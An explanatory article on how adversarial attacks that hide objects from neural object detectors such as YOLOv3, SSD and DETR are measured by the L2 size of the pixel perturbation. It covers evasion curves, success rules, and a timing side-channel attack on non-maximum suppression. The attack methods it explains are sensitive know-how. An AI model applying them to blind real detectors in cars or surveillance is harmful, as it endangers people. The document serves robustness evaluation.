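# Measuring attacks on object detectors by the L2 size of the perturbation

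## What is being measured when an attack on an object detector is given an L2 size?

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class ("person", "dog", "stop sign") and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driverless cars, robots and surveillance systems depend on detectors. Someone who slightly changes an image's pixel values in the right pattern can make a detector's output badly wrong, even though the picture looks much the same to a person. For example, the box around a pedestrian can disappear. Researchers have studied this weakness in image-reading networks since 2013.

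Researchers who compare attacks on object detectors want to know how much each attack had to change the image. They often use the L2 norm, which summarizes the whole change as one number, so a paper can report that hiding a certain pedestrian took an L2 norm of 3. The norm is easy to calculate, but "hiding" is harder to define because it depends on detector settings that are unrelated to the size of the change.

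### From pixels to boxes

The network inside a detector produces a large set of candidate boxes, many of which cover the same object, and gives each box its own score. The first version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once", a widely used family of detectors) divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted two boxes for each cell, so it produced 98 candidates for every image. YOLO is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine them.

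The detector discards most of its candidate boxes. It first removes those that score below a fixed confidence threshold. The remaining boxes may still include several for one object. To find these duplicates, the detector measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if two boxes are each 100 × 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

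Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes the duplicates. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes it as a loop that keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the boxes that are left. In an example from *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023), the network puts three boxes on one person, with scores of 1.0, 0.98 and 0.98, and NMS leaves one.

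Some newer detectors skip the last step, NMS. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks still use it, while YOLOv10, their own YOLO26 and the transformer-based DETR family learn to give one box per object directly. The detectors without NMS also score their boxes, so an object can disappear from their output in much the same way.

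### What counts as hiding an object

Evading a detector means changing an image so that the detector no longer reports an object it reported before. Every candidate box that covers the object has to fail. If an attacker lowered only the 1.0 box in the example to 0.3, NMS would let one of the 0.98 boxes through in its place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says that evading a detector is harder than fooling an image classifier, which assigns one label to the whole picture, because the attack has to work on several boxes of different scales at once.

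The detector's confidence threshold also affects the L2 size. Biton and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 when they profiled YOLOv3's behaviour. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show an attack that removes a cake the detector had reported with a confidence of 0.273. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector would not have reported the cake in the first place. A low threshold lets weakly detected objects into the test, and these presumably take a smaller perturbation to hide than an object that starts at 0.95, whose score has further to fall. Two L2 figures for the same detector at different thresholds therefore measure somewhat different things.

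NIST uses "evasion" more broadly, for any attack that alters the input of a finished model to change its output. Detectors offer several such outcomes besides a vanished object, which Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, sort by their effect:

- Mislabelling keeps the box and changes the class.
- Fabrication makes the detector report objects that are not there.
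- A shifting attack moves the boxes off the objects they belong to.
- Some attacks have no particular error in view and only need the output to be wrong, and a few aim to slow the detector down.

If an attack makes the detector label a dog "cat", whether the dog counts as hidden depends on the definition of "hidden". L2 sizes measured under different definitions are not comparable.

### What the attacker has to work with

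A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which small change to each pixel lowers a score fastest. A score-based attacker can only submit images and read the output, which includes confidence scores that show whether a change helped. With label-only access, which NIST calls "decision-based", the attacker gets no scores. For a detector, this usually means the attacker sees only boxes and class names. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Boundary Attack, argued that this setting deserves study because attackers in most real-world applications have neither the model's details nor its scores.

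The L2 size of an attack depends partly on the attacker's access to the detector, because a poorly informed search tends to end with a larger perturbation than necessary. Biton and colleagues tested this on 280 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They compared a label-only attack on YOLOv3 with a version that also used the detector's response time, which leaks some information about the scores the attacker can't see. The version that used timing hid objects with markedly smaller L2 norms, even though the detector was the same. A large norm may therefore mean that the detector is robust or only that the attacker had little information, and the norm alone is not enough to tell which.

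### The norm itself

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The list has N = height × width × 3 numbers. One common version of the SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector) takes images of 300 × 300 pixels, so N = 270,000.

Call the original image x and the altered one x′. The perturbation is their difference, value by value: δ = x′ − x. Its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

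‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

An example with four values is enough to show how the L2 size works. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1; on a different scale, the same change would have a different L2 size.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Altered | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Change | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Change squared | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 |

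The squares add up to 0.0081, and the square root of that is 0.09.

Squaring removes the sign of each change and gives large changes more weight. The change in the fourth value makes up about a third of the total absolute change but 44% of the sum of squares. The norm also ignores position, so it would still be 0.09 if the four changes were shuffled among the four places. This is one reason the norm is at best a rough guide to what a person would notice.

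Papers do not always use "L2" to mean this quantity. Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe theirs as the squared Euclidean distance, and they normalise their measures by the image's height, width and number of colour channels. Taken literally, their description gives 0.0081 / 4, or about 0.002, for the example, where the standard definition gives 0.09. Readers comparing figures from two papers should first check how each defines L2.

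### Why success needs a price

Painting a whole image black makes any object in it disappear. Biton and colleagues used all-black images as a baseline because they expected the detector to find nothing in them. But blacking out an image takes a very large perturbation. For a 300 × 300 color image with values around 0.5, its L2 norm is about 0.5 × √270,000, or 260. An attack that succeeds at that size shows nothing about the detector.

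The Boundary Attack illustrates the same point. It starts from a large perturbation that already fools the model and then only tries to shrink it. Size was also central at the beginning of the field. According to NIST, Szegedy and colleagues, whose 2013 work gave "adversarial examples" their name, looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make an image classifier output a chosen class.

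### Setting the size or searching for it

An attacker thus has two things to trade off, the damage and the size of the change. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attacks on image classifiers, divide attacks into two families according to which of the two they hold fixed. Carried over to a detector, the families look like this:

- A fixed-budget attack takes a limit ε in advance and does as much damage as it can with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.
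- A minimum-norm attack takes the damage as given (the object must vanish) and searches for the smallest ‖δ‖₂ that achieves it.

In both cases the altered values must stay within the range that an image can hold.

A minimum-norm attack finds a perturbation size for each object, whereas a fixed-budget attack shows only which objects it can hide within one limit. Suppose a minimum-norm attack hides five objects at norms of 1.2, 2.0, 2.9, 4.1 and 7.5. We can calculate the success rate at any limit from these norms. At ε = 3, for example, three of the five objects are hidden, or 60%. The median, 2.9, is roughly the size needed to hide half the objects, and Cinà and colleagues note that papers on minimum-norm attacks often report only this figure. A fixed-budget attack at ε = 3 would also hide three objects if it searched equally well, but it would not show that the other two needed 4.1 and 7.5.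 A plot of the share of objects hidden at every limit, called the evasion curve, keeps all of this information.

Results from image classifiers show how much a single limit can mislead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) took defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each model at one fixed limit, ε, and varied that limit. Nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the L2 norm. Models lose accuracy at different rates as the limit grows, so their accuracy curves can cross. There is no obvious reason to expect detectors to be less affected by the choice of limit.

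In most of the literature, "budget" means ε, a cap that the experimenter chooses beforehand, but Biton and colleagues use "evasion budget" for an outcome, the L2 norm "needed to hide an object from YOLO using the algorithm". That figure describes one attack on one detector, and a better search might have found a smaller change. The finished perturbation can also exceed the cap. Winter and colleagues found that one attack run with a nominal ε of 5 produced a perturbation whose largest single change was 7. It is safer to compute the norm from the original and altered images than to rely on the setting.

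### Scoring a whole test set

Papers that fix the budget usually report how the attack changes the detector's accuracy, most often measured by mAP@50, mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a human annotator's box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is mAP@50. The names of these scores vary. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reserves "mAP" for an average over several IoU limits and writes AP@γ for the score at a single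 one.

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) provides a typical case. They attacked a standard SSD detector on the 4,952 test images of Pascal VOC, which cover 20 classes, with an L2 limit of 3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. An attack designed to make objects vanish lowered its mAP@50 from 78.7 to 2.2. A norm of 3 is little more than 1% of the norm needed to black out such an image, so the detector is fragile. But an attack designed to make the detector report nonexistent objects lowered the score to 1.9 at the same limit, so one cannot tell from mAP@50 alone whether an attack caused missed objects or false detections.

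Average precision also may not reflect a successful evasion, because it depends on how the boxes rank against each other, while evasion depends on whether a score falls below a fixed threshold. If an attack lowered the score of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.5 and false boxes stayed below 0.5, a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would report nothing, but its mAP@50, calculated over all thresholds, could remain almost unchanged.

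Each paper defines success for itself when it reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Winter and colleagues single this out as an obstacle to comparing results, although the rate seems to be a more direct score for evasion. For one of the vanishing attacks that Nguyen and colleagues survey, an image counts as a success only if every box in it is gone. Hiding four pedestrians out of five scores zero under that rule, but 80% if success is counted object by object.

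## How is the budget for evading a given share of objects measured?

Once an attack has produced a perturbation norm for each object, the experimenter sorts the norms from smallest to largest. The budget for evading a share q of the objects is the norm at which that share has disappeared.

Suppose an attack on ten objects succeeds at these norms:

0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 4.0, 9.0

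Five of the ten objects disappear at norms of 1.1 or less, so the budget for half of them is 1.1. The budget for 90% is the ninth-smallest norm, 4.0. Hiding all ten requires a budget of 9.0, more than twice as much, because one object disappears only at that norm.

### The evasion curve

Let dᵢ be the norm recorded for object i, out of n objects. As a formula, the evasion curve is:

E(ε) = (number of objects with dᵢ ≤ ε) / n

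The plot of E(ε) rises in steps of 1/n, one at each recorded norm. The budget for share q is the smallest ε at which E(ε) reaches q, which is the k-th smallest norm, where k is qn rounded up. Statistical software may give a slightly different figure for one half, since the usual median of ten numbers is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth (here 1.2, not 1.1). With hundreds of objects the difference is negligible.

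For image classifiers, Scionis and colleagues instead plot the share of images that the classifier still gets right, which are those with dᵢ > ε. If a detector found every object before the attack, its evasion curve is 1 minus the share of objects it still finds.

Running a fixed-budget attack at several limits can also produce a curve, but usually a coarse one. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, tried to make detectors mistake one object per photograph for something of another class. They capped the largest change to any pixel value (the L-infinity norm) at 10, 20 or 30 grey levels out of 255. Against the detector DETR, the attack succeeded on 29.0%, 48.0% and 58.8% of images. These three points show only that the budget for 50% success is between 20 and 30 grey levels.

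A curve of this kind can fall as the limit rises. A simpler version of the same attack fooled YOLOv3 on 92.2% of images at 20 grey levels but on 91.1% at 30. The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does, but the search did slightly worse. A curve built from recorded norms never falls, because an object that disappears at 1.1 counts as hidden at every larger limit.

Running a fixed-budget attack at closely spaced limits gives nearly the same information as a minimum-norm attack. In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) limited the number of altered pixels instead of the L2 size, and raised the limit step by step until DETR no longer detected a person. In their examples, a square patch had to cover around 30% of the person's pixels, while their own pattern, which follows the object's outline, needed less than 3%.

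### Which number to take from the curve

Few papers print the whole curve in a reusable form, so the choice of summary matters. The mean of the ten norms above is 2.23, which is larger than seven of them. The object at 9.0 accounts for 40% of the total. If it had needed 90 instead of 9, the mean would rise to 10.33, but the 50% and 90% budgets would not change. A third summary is the mean over the easier half of the objects, here 0.74.

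These summaries can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Let attack A be the one above and let attack B hide the same ten objects at more even norms:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Norms, sorted | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 4.0, 9.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 |
| 50% budget | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 90% budget | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 2.23 | 1.38 |
| Mean of the easier half | 0.74 | 1.10 |

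A has the smaller 50% budget and the smaller mean over the easier half, while B has the smaller 90% budget and overall mean. Their curves cross at a norm of 1.4, where each attack has hidden six objects. A has hidden more objects at every smaller norm from 0.4 up, and B has hidden more from 1.5 until both have hidden everything. The lower end of the curves shows how exposed the weakest detections are, and A is the better attack for measuring this. B is the stronger attack for testing whether nearly every object can be hidden.

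The mean norm equals the area between the evasion curve and the 100% line, because each object contributes a strip of height 1/n and length dᵢ to that area. Scionis and colleagues use the corresponding area for classifiers to score attacks, with a smaller area meaning a stronger attack. They measure the area only up to the perturbation size at which the best results from all their attacks combined leave no image correctly classified.

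In practice, the measurement has to stop at some norm C, and the choice of C can determine whether A or B ranks first. Stopping at C is the same as replacing every dᵢ above C with C. With C = 4, the area is 1.73 for A and 1.38 for B, so B ranks first. With C = 1.4, the area is 1.06 for A and 1.25 for B, so A ranks first.

Plot labels do not always make clear which summary is plotted. Biton and colleagues, whose YOLOv3 experiment is described below, label their main plot as the budget "required to evade a percentage of objects", which sounds like a quantile. They label the plot for their step-size experiment as the "average evasion budget" needed to evade a percentage, which could also mean a running mean over the objects hidden so far. In the ten-object example, the quantile is 1.1 at 50% and 9.0 at 100%, while the running mean is 0.74 at 50% and 2.23 at 100%.

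A small sample makes all of these numbers imprecise, especially the upper quantiles. If the ten objects are a random sample, a 98% confidence interval for the true 50% budget runs from the second norm to the ninth (0.6 to 4.0). With 280 objects, the number Biton and colleagues used, a 95% interval runs from about the 124th smallest norm to the 157th, which is narrow enough for most purposes. For the 90% budget, the interval runs from roughly the 242nd to the 262nd. This spans fewer objects, but evasion curves tend to flatten near the top, so a difference of a few objects there can mean a large difference in norm.

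### Objects the attack never hides

Searches sometimes run out of time or reach a size limit while the object is still in the detector's output. Leaving such objects out of the average makes an attack look better when it fails on hard objects. Suppose attack A stopped whenever the norm passed 1.5. It would then fail on the four hardest objects, and the mean over its six successes would be 0.83. It would look almost three times as efficient as the full version, whose mean is 2.23, even though the full version also hides those six objects.

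The safer convention is to give each failure an infinite norm. The curve then levels off at 60%, the attack's success rate. The 50% budget is still 1.1. There is no 90% budget and no finite mean, which is accurate because the attack hides only 60% of the objects. Entering the cap of 1.5 for each failure instead gives a mean of 1.10, but this is only a lower bound on the mean a complete search would find.

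Before building their full attack, Navaratnarajah and colleagues made simple one-step changes to the pixels on which a detection depends, some inside the object's box and some outside it. Changes inside the box removed YOLO's detection 7.8% of the time, and changes outside it 3.3%. The outside changes had the lower L2 norm, but that does not make them the better attack, because they succeeded less than half as often, and perhaps only on objects that were easy to hide anyway.

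### Objects the detector had already missed

Detectors miss some objects in unaltered images. If the experimenter counts these as evaded, the curve starts above zero even without a perturbation.

Tests by Zhang and colleagues show how large this head start can be. They selected 1,000 people and vehicles from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, and measured how many each detector found. Without any attack, YOLOX, a later member of the YOLO family, found 98.8% of them, and YOLOv3 found 83.1%. An attack that brings YOLOv3 down to 50% has hidden 40% of the objects it originally detected, while one that brings YOLOX down to 50% has hidden 49%. The budgets for leaving half the objects undetected would therefore correspond to hiding different shares of the objects each detector originally found.

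Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that such misses should not count as successful attacks and should be removed from the test set. They kept an image only if the detector had found at least one object of the category under study. A street scene with five cars therefore stays in even if the detector found just one of them, so an evasion budget needs a filter on individual objects instead. Teli and Oh also used images the detector had been trained on, because it was likely to find more of the objects in them, but objects familiar from training may be harder to hide than new ones.

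### The measurement on YOLOv3

Biton and colleagues used 280 randomly chosen images to plot evasion curves for their two searches, one that used only the detector's labels and one that also used its running time. Each search worked on a crop around the object. The team resized images to 416 × 416 pixels to suit YOLOv3.

Running time indicates how confident the network is about an object. When confidence is higher, more of the object's candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold, so non-maximum suppression takes longer to compare them. In a preliminary test on objects from 1,500 images, the rank correlation between the number of boxes and the suppression step's running time was 0.83, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. Placing copies of the same object side by side in one larger image raised the correlation, to 0.90 for a 7 × 7 grid.

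Both versions of the search try small random variations of the image, shift the image according to the detector's responses, and stop when the detector no longer finds the object. The timing version favours variations that the detector processes faster. The label-only baseline scores a variation positively if the detector misses the object and negatively otherwise. Both use 20 variations per round, with the same spread and step length. The baseline omits the tiled copies, which are useful only with the timing signal.

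Biton and colleagues describe the timing version's L2 norms, measured on pixel values from 0 to 1, as significantly smaller but give no statistical test. They published the result only as curves and don't give the norm at which half the objects, or any other share, had disappeared in either the main text or the appendix. The appendix adds curves for the L-infinity norm and for mean squared error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values. If all the images are the same size, mean squared error ranks the objects exactly as L2 does, so that curve is not independent evidence.

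Biton and colleagues also do not state whether they computed the norm between the original image and the hidden one before or after resizing. This matters when comparing their absolute norms with those of another paper, because a 100 × 100 crop has 30,000 pixel values and its 416 × 416 version has 519,168. The README of the public code, dudi709's *Timing-Based-Attack*, describes installation and a short demonstration but gives no norms. The uncertainty matters less for the comparison between the two searches, since both presumably used the same convention.

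Some of the tiled copies go undetected even before the attack starts, probably because the detector receives each one at a lower resolution. Biton and colleagues counted the detected copies for each of the 280 images and found that the average norm was smaller where more copies were detected. They take this as confirmation that a stronger timing signal makes a better attack. The explanation is plausible, and the most obvious alternative would predict the opposite result, since an object that is still detected after shrinking is probably easy to detect and should be harder to hide. But the number of detected copies was not assigned at random, so running the search on the same objects with different amounts of tiling would be a cleaner test.

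### How much the comparison can bear

Both searches used the same detector, images and step settings, so something about the timing signal very likely caused the smaller norms. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond these two searches.

The main weakness is the baseline, which the researchers built by removing information from their own method. The search starts at the original image, where the detector may well report the object in all 20 variations. If it does, every variation gets the same label, and the labels don't indicate which direction to move in. The baseline still takes a full-length step in an effectively random direction. Random steps in a space with this many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so 100 of them produce a perturbation about ten steps long that has barely moved towards hiding the object. Some of the baseline's norm probably comes from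 these random steps.

The Boundary Attack avoids the problem because it shrinks a perturbation that already works. A search of that type would have been a stronger baseline, but Biton and colleagues describe theirs as the first label-only attack on an object detector, so they had no established one to compare against. Their result is good evidence that timing helps this particular search, but much weaker evidence that timing beats the best an attacker could do with labels alone.

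The experiment also used just one detector, YOLOv3. Biton and colleagues point out that the attack applies only to detectors that use non-maximum suppression.

The two searches may also have used different amounts of computation. A query is one run of the detector on an image, and each round of either search takes a little over 20 queries. Biton and colleagues do not report how many rounds the searches needed, so the total number of queries is unknown for both. If the timing version needed twice as many queries, part of its advantage might come from the longer search, but if it needed fewer, its advantage is larger than the curves show. Tiled images take longer to process than single ones, so equal numbers of queries would not mean equal computing time.

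Query counts for attacks on detectors vary widely. Nguyen and colleagues cite measurements of 50 to 100 queries for two attacks and more than 600 for a third. Cai and colleagues allowed only five in their main comparison because they did most of the work on other detectors that they could inspect freely. Reaching an L2 norm of 2 after five queries is a very different result from reaching it after 50,000. For classifiers, Scionis and colleagues therefore compare combinations of attacks at fixed totals from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as a query. Under the L2 norm, their combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defended models, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. An evasion curve for a detector could also state the query total at which it was measured.

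Which objects are hardest to hide can depend on whether difficulty is measured by the size of the perturbation or the length of the search. Teli and Oh searched for a single perturbation that would hide a whole category across many images, and they tracked detection as its norm grew and as the search ran longer. Stop signs were the easiest of five categories to hide when judged by the norm. They were the second hardest, after people, when the categories were ranked by search length and whole images were counted.

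The two curves don't show how the searches compare on individual images. Both searches apparently attacked the same 280 images, so the images on which the timing version did better could be counted, but sorting the norms discards this pairing. Suppose one attack hides ten objects at norms of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and another hides the first nine at 2 to 10 and the last at 1. Their evasion curves are identical, yet the first attack did better on nine of the ten objects. The number of objects on which each attack did better, or the median per-object difference in norm, would complement the curves and take almost no extra work to report.

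### What counts as evaded

Every norm on an evasion curve depends on the search's stopping rule. Biton and colleagues stop the search when the detector no longer detects the object. They do not specify whether a box in the same place with a different label would count as a detection.

Other papers do state their rules, which differ widely. EBAD, the attack by Cai and colleagues, succeeds if the detector reports the attacker's chosen class in the object's region with an IoU above 0.3. The attacker always chooses a class that the detector had not reported in the image before the attack. For ASC, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, an object still counts as detected if some box overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5 and has a confidence above 0.5 (0.3 for two of their nine detectors). Their stated rule does not mention the class. ShiftAttack moves boxes off their objects. According to Winter and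 colleagues, its success rate counts an object only if no correct box matches it and an incorrect box with the same label overlaps it sufficiently.

Suppose an attacker targets a photograph of a person and, in the case of EBAD, wants the detector to report a dog. Suppose also that a correct box needs an IoU of 0.5, ShiftAttack's rule allows an overlap of 0.4 for the misplaced box, and ASC uses its usual confidence threshold of 0.5.

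| The detector's output after the attack | EBAD | ASC | ShiftAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box near the person | Failure | Success | Failure |
| "Dog" box in the right place, confidence 0.9 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "Person" box shifted to an IoU of 0.4, confidence 0.9 | Failure | Success | Success |
| "Person" box in the right place, confidence 0.4 | Failure | Success | Failure |

No outcome counts as a success under all three rules. Two of them count complete disappearance as a failure, although it is the outcome that matters most for a pedestrian in front of a car.

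If one rule accepts every perturbation that another accepts, and others besides, its smallest successful norm cannot be larger for any object. For example, a perturbation that pushes every box on the person below a confidence of 0.3 has also pushed them below 0.5, so the smallest norm that works at a threshold of 0.3 cannot be lower than the smallest that works at 0.5. A higher threshold makes each object easier to hide, but it also excludes the weakly detected objects, which were probably the easiest to hide. These two effects move the 50% budget in opposite directions, so nobody can correct a published budget for its threshold without the data on each object. The rules used by EBAD and ShiftAttack do not nest in this way, and there is no reason to expect either one to give consistently smaller norms.

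The ASC tests used different confidence thresholds for different detectors, which makes the results hard to compare. After the basic version of the attack, DETR still detected 25.3% of the people, while two of its successors, DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR, detected 4.0% and 2.6%. The successors had a lower threshold, 0.3, which should have made their objects harder to hide, so the threshold alone does not explain why they did worse. But a confidence of 0.3 may not mean the same for the successors as for DETR. Zhang and colleagues note that the successors were trained with a different loss function, which can change how high the scores typically are.

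Some researchers use scores that don't require matching boxes to objects. Nguyen and colleagues describe two. The first is the share of images in which the detector still reports at least one object above a set confidence, and the second is the average number of reported objects per image. Both are easy to plot against the perturbation's L2 norm. Because the second score only counts boxes, a new false box can offset the loss of a correct one.

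### Detector studies since 2025

Recent work on detectors reports the L2 norm more often, but usually alongside measures other than the share of objects hidden. Lébé and colleagues come closest to a full curve, plotting mAP@50 for L2 limits from 0 to 1 on 1,000 images from LARD, a collection of runway pictures for aircraft landings. Their attack targets the position of the boxes, so the curve shows loss of accuracy rather than the share of objects hidden.

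Their results on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, show how a ranking can change with the limit. They compared two modified versions of the SSD detector, LipSSD and SLipSSD. SLipSSD is more accurate on clean images. At small limits, some attacks reduce its accuracy more than LipSSD's, but it still scores higher because it started higher. At a limit of 3.0, LipSSD scores higher under every attack they tried. An evasion curve restricted to objects that each detector had found would separate accuracy on clean images from accuracy lost under attack, since both detectors would start at zero.

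Navaratnarajah and colleagues count disappearances separately from changed labels and new false detections. They use only images with exactly one valid detection, so they don't have to choose between counting images and counting objects. They report average L2 distances alongside a success rate, but not the L2 norm needed to evade a given share of objects.

The benchmark by Winter and colleagues uses L2 as one of two measures of how much an attack changes the image, and it replaces the success rate with two new scores. The first is average precision with all classes merged into one, so an object with the wrong label still counts as found. The second is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. An attack that only changes labels lowers the second score and leaves the first mostly unchanged, while an attack that makes objects vanish lowers both. Using both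 scores avoids having to choose whether a changed label counts. Evasion budgets could be split the same way, with one curve for objects that lost their box and another for objects that lost either the box or the right label.

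## Is the reported budget the smallest that would work?

If a search hides an object at a norm of 2.9, a norm of 2.8 might also have been enough, or even 0.3. The smallest norm that works is the solution to an optimisation problem. For an image x and one object in it:

d* = the smallest ‖δ‖₂ for which the detector does not report the object in x + δ, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Any perturbation that hides the object has a norm of at least d*, so each norm that an attack records is an upper bound on d*, and the attack's evasion curve never rises above the true curve. An attack that hides an object at 0.5 proves that the detector is fragile there, but if an attack finds nothing below 5, the detector isn't necessarily robust, because a better search might succeed at 0.5.

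Finding the smallest perturbation that works is a non-convex problem, so a search can get stuck at one that no small adjustment improves, even though a much smaller one exists. Researchers have often concluded that a model was robust when their search was weak. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that more powerful attacks later defeated the vast majority of recently published defences.

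### The effect of the step size

Biton and colleagues showed that a budget can depend on the search's settings. They ran their timing-based search on 100 random COCO images with step sizes of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, keeping the other settings fixed. Smaller steps gave smaller average norms. Their main comparison used a step size of 0.5, so the same method could probably have found smaller budgets with smaller steps.

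The search rescales each round's direction to a norm of 1 and multiplies it by the step size, so every update has the same norm, however close the object is to vanishing. Once the detector first misses the object, the search does not go on to shrink the perturbation.

The last update can overshoot, but by no more than one step. Biton and colleagues measured these norms on the 0 to 255 scale. The search seems to use the same scale, since its random variations change pixel values by up to 25. A norm of 2 on that scale is the same as changing one pixel value by two grey levels, so overshoot can explain very little of the reported budget.

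Wandering probably matters more. The timing signal gives the search better guidance than the label-only baseline had, but most of each update still points in useless directions and leaves a residue in the perturbation. Suppose the object vanishes once the perturbation has moved a distance D in the best direction, and each update of length λ moves only ρλ that way. The search then needs D/(ρλ) updates. If the useless parts are independent of each other, the final norm is about:

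√(D² + Dλ(1 − ρ²)/ρ)

With the invented values D = 100 and ρ = 0.02, this gives:

| Step size λ | Updates needed | Final norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20,000 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 112 |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 122 |
| 2.0 | 2,500 | 141 |

In the experiment, each halving of the step size doubles the number of updates and brings a smaller gain than the one before. Scaling down the finished perturbation would not help much, because it shrinks the useful part along with the residue that doesn't help hide the object, and the detector soon finds the object again. A better search has to remove the residue while keeping the object hidden.

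### A search that adjusts its own limit

Minimum-norm attacks are designed to do this. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues developed for image classifiers, works with a margin L, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. L is negative when the classifier is wrong. The attack keeps a perturbation δ and a limit ε on its norm, both of which start at zero, and repeats three steps:

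1. It updates the limit ε, using the rules below.
2. It moves δ a short way in the direction that lowers L fastest.
3. If the norm of δ now exceeds ε, it scales δ back to ε. It also clips any pixel value that has left the valid range.

The rule for ε depends on what the search has achieved so far:

- Before the first success, ε = ‖δ‖₂ + L/‖∇L‖₂, where ‖∇L‖₂ is the steepest rate at which L changes as the image changes. This is the norm at which L would reach zero if it kept falling at that rate.
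- If the current image fools the classifier, the attack saves δ if it is the smallest success so far. It then lowers the limit to ε(1 − γ), or to the smallest successful norm if that is lower.
- If an earlier image fooled the classifier but the current one does not, the limit rises to ε(1 + γ).

If L starts at 3 and the steepest rate is 2, the first limit is 3/2 = 1.5. Suppose the classifier is still right when δ reaches that norm, with L now at 0.4 and the rate unchanged. The limit then becomes 1.5 + 0.4/2 = 1.7. If the attack succeeds there and γ = 0.05, the next limit is 1.7 × 0.95 = 1.615. If it fails at that size, the limit goes back up to 1.615 × 1.05, or about 1.696. Both γ and the length of the moves shrink during the run, so the search closes in on the boundary between success and failure. It returns the smallest successful perturbation found, which need not be the last.

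Carlini and Wagner's older attack minimises the perturbation's norm plus a penalty, with no explicit limit on the norm. The penalty is a constant c times the margin by which the correct class still leads. If c is too small, the attack returns a tiny perturbation that doesn't work, and if c is too large, it succeeds with a needlessly large one. The right value differs from image to image, so the attack has to repeat the optimisation for several values of c. Pintor and colleagues allowed nine values, with up to 250 iterations each.

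On one classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the penalty method reached a median L2 norm of 4.22 and FMN reached 1.23. FMN needed an average of 94 queries to get within 10% of its final result, and the penalty method needed 799. The gap in L2 norm was smaller on three defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the two methods ended within about 10% of each other.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. For another digit classifier, Pintor and colleagues found a median budget of 0.79 with an attack called DDN and 2.97 with one called FAB when they tuned each attack separately for every image. When they used one setting for all images, DDN's median rose to 1.15 and FAB's to 16.30. Running only FAB with a single setting would have overstated this classifier's budget about twentyfold. FMN, with medians of 0.94 and 1.56, again did not find the smallest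 budget.

### Distance from the best known norm

Since d* is unknown, researchers can only compare an attack with the best result that any attack has found. Cinà and colleagues did this for 102 implementations of attacks on image classifiers, allowing each up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They built a combined evasion curve from the smallest norm that any attack found for each image. An attack's "optimality" is the area under its evasion curve divided by the area under the combined curve, up to the norm at which the combined curve reaches 100%.

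Suppose that, in the ten-object example, the order of difficulty is the same for attacks A and B. Taking the smaller norm for each object gives a combined curve that reaches 100% at 2.0. The area up to that point is 0.81 for the combined curve, 0.72 for A and 0.62 for B, so A scores 89% and B 77%. A's norm of 9.0 on the hardest object counts only as 2.0, so an attack can score high despite doing very poorly on a few objects.

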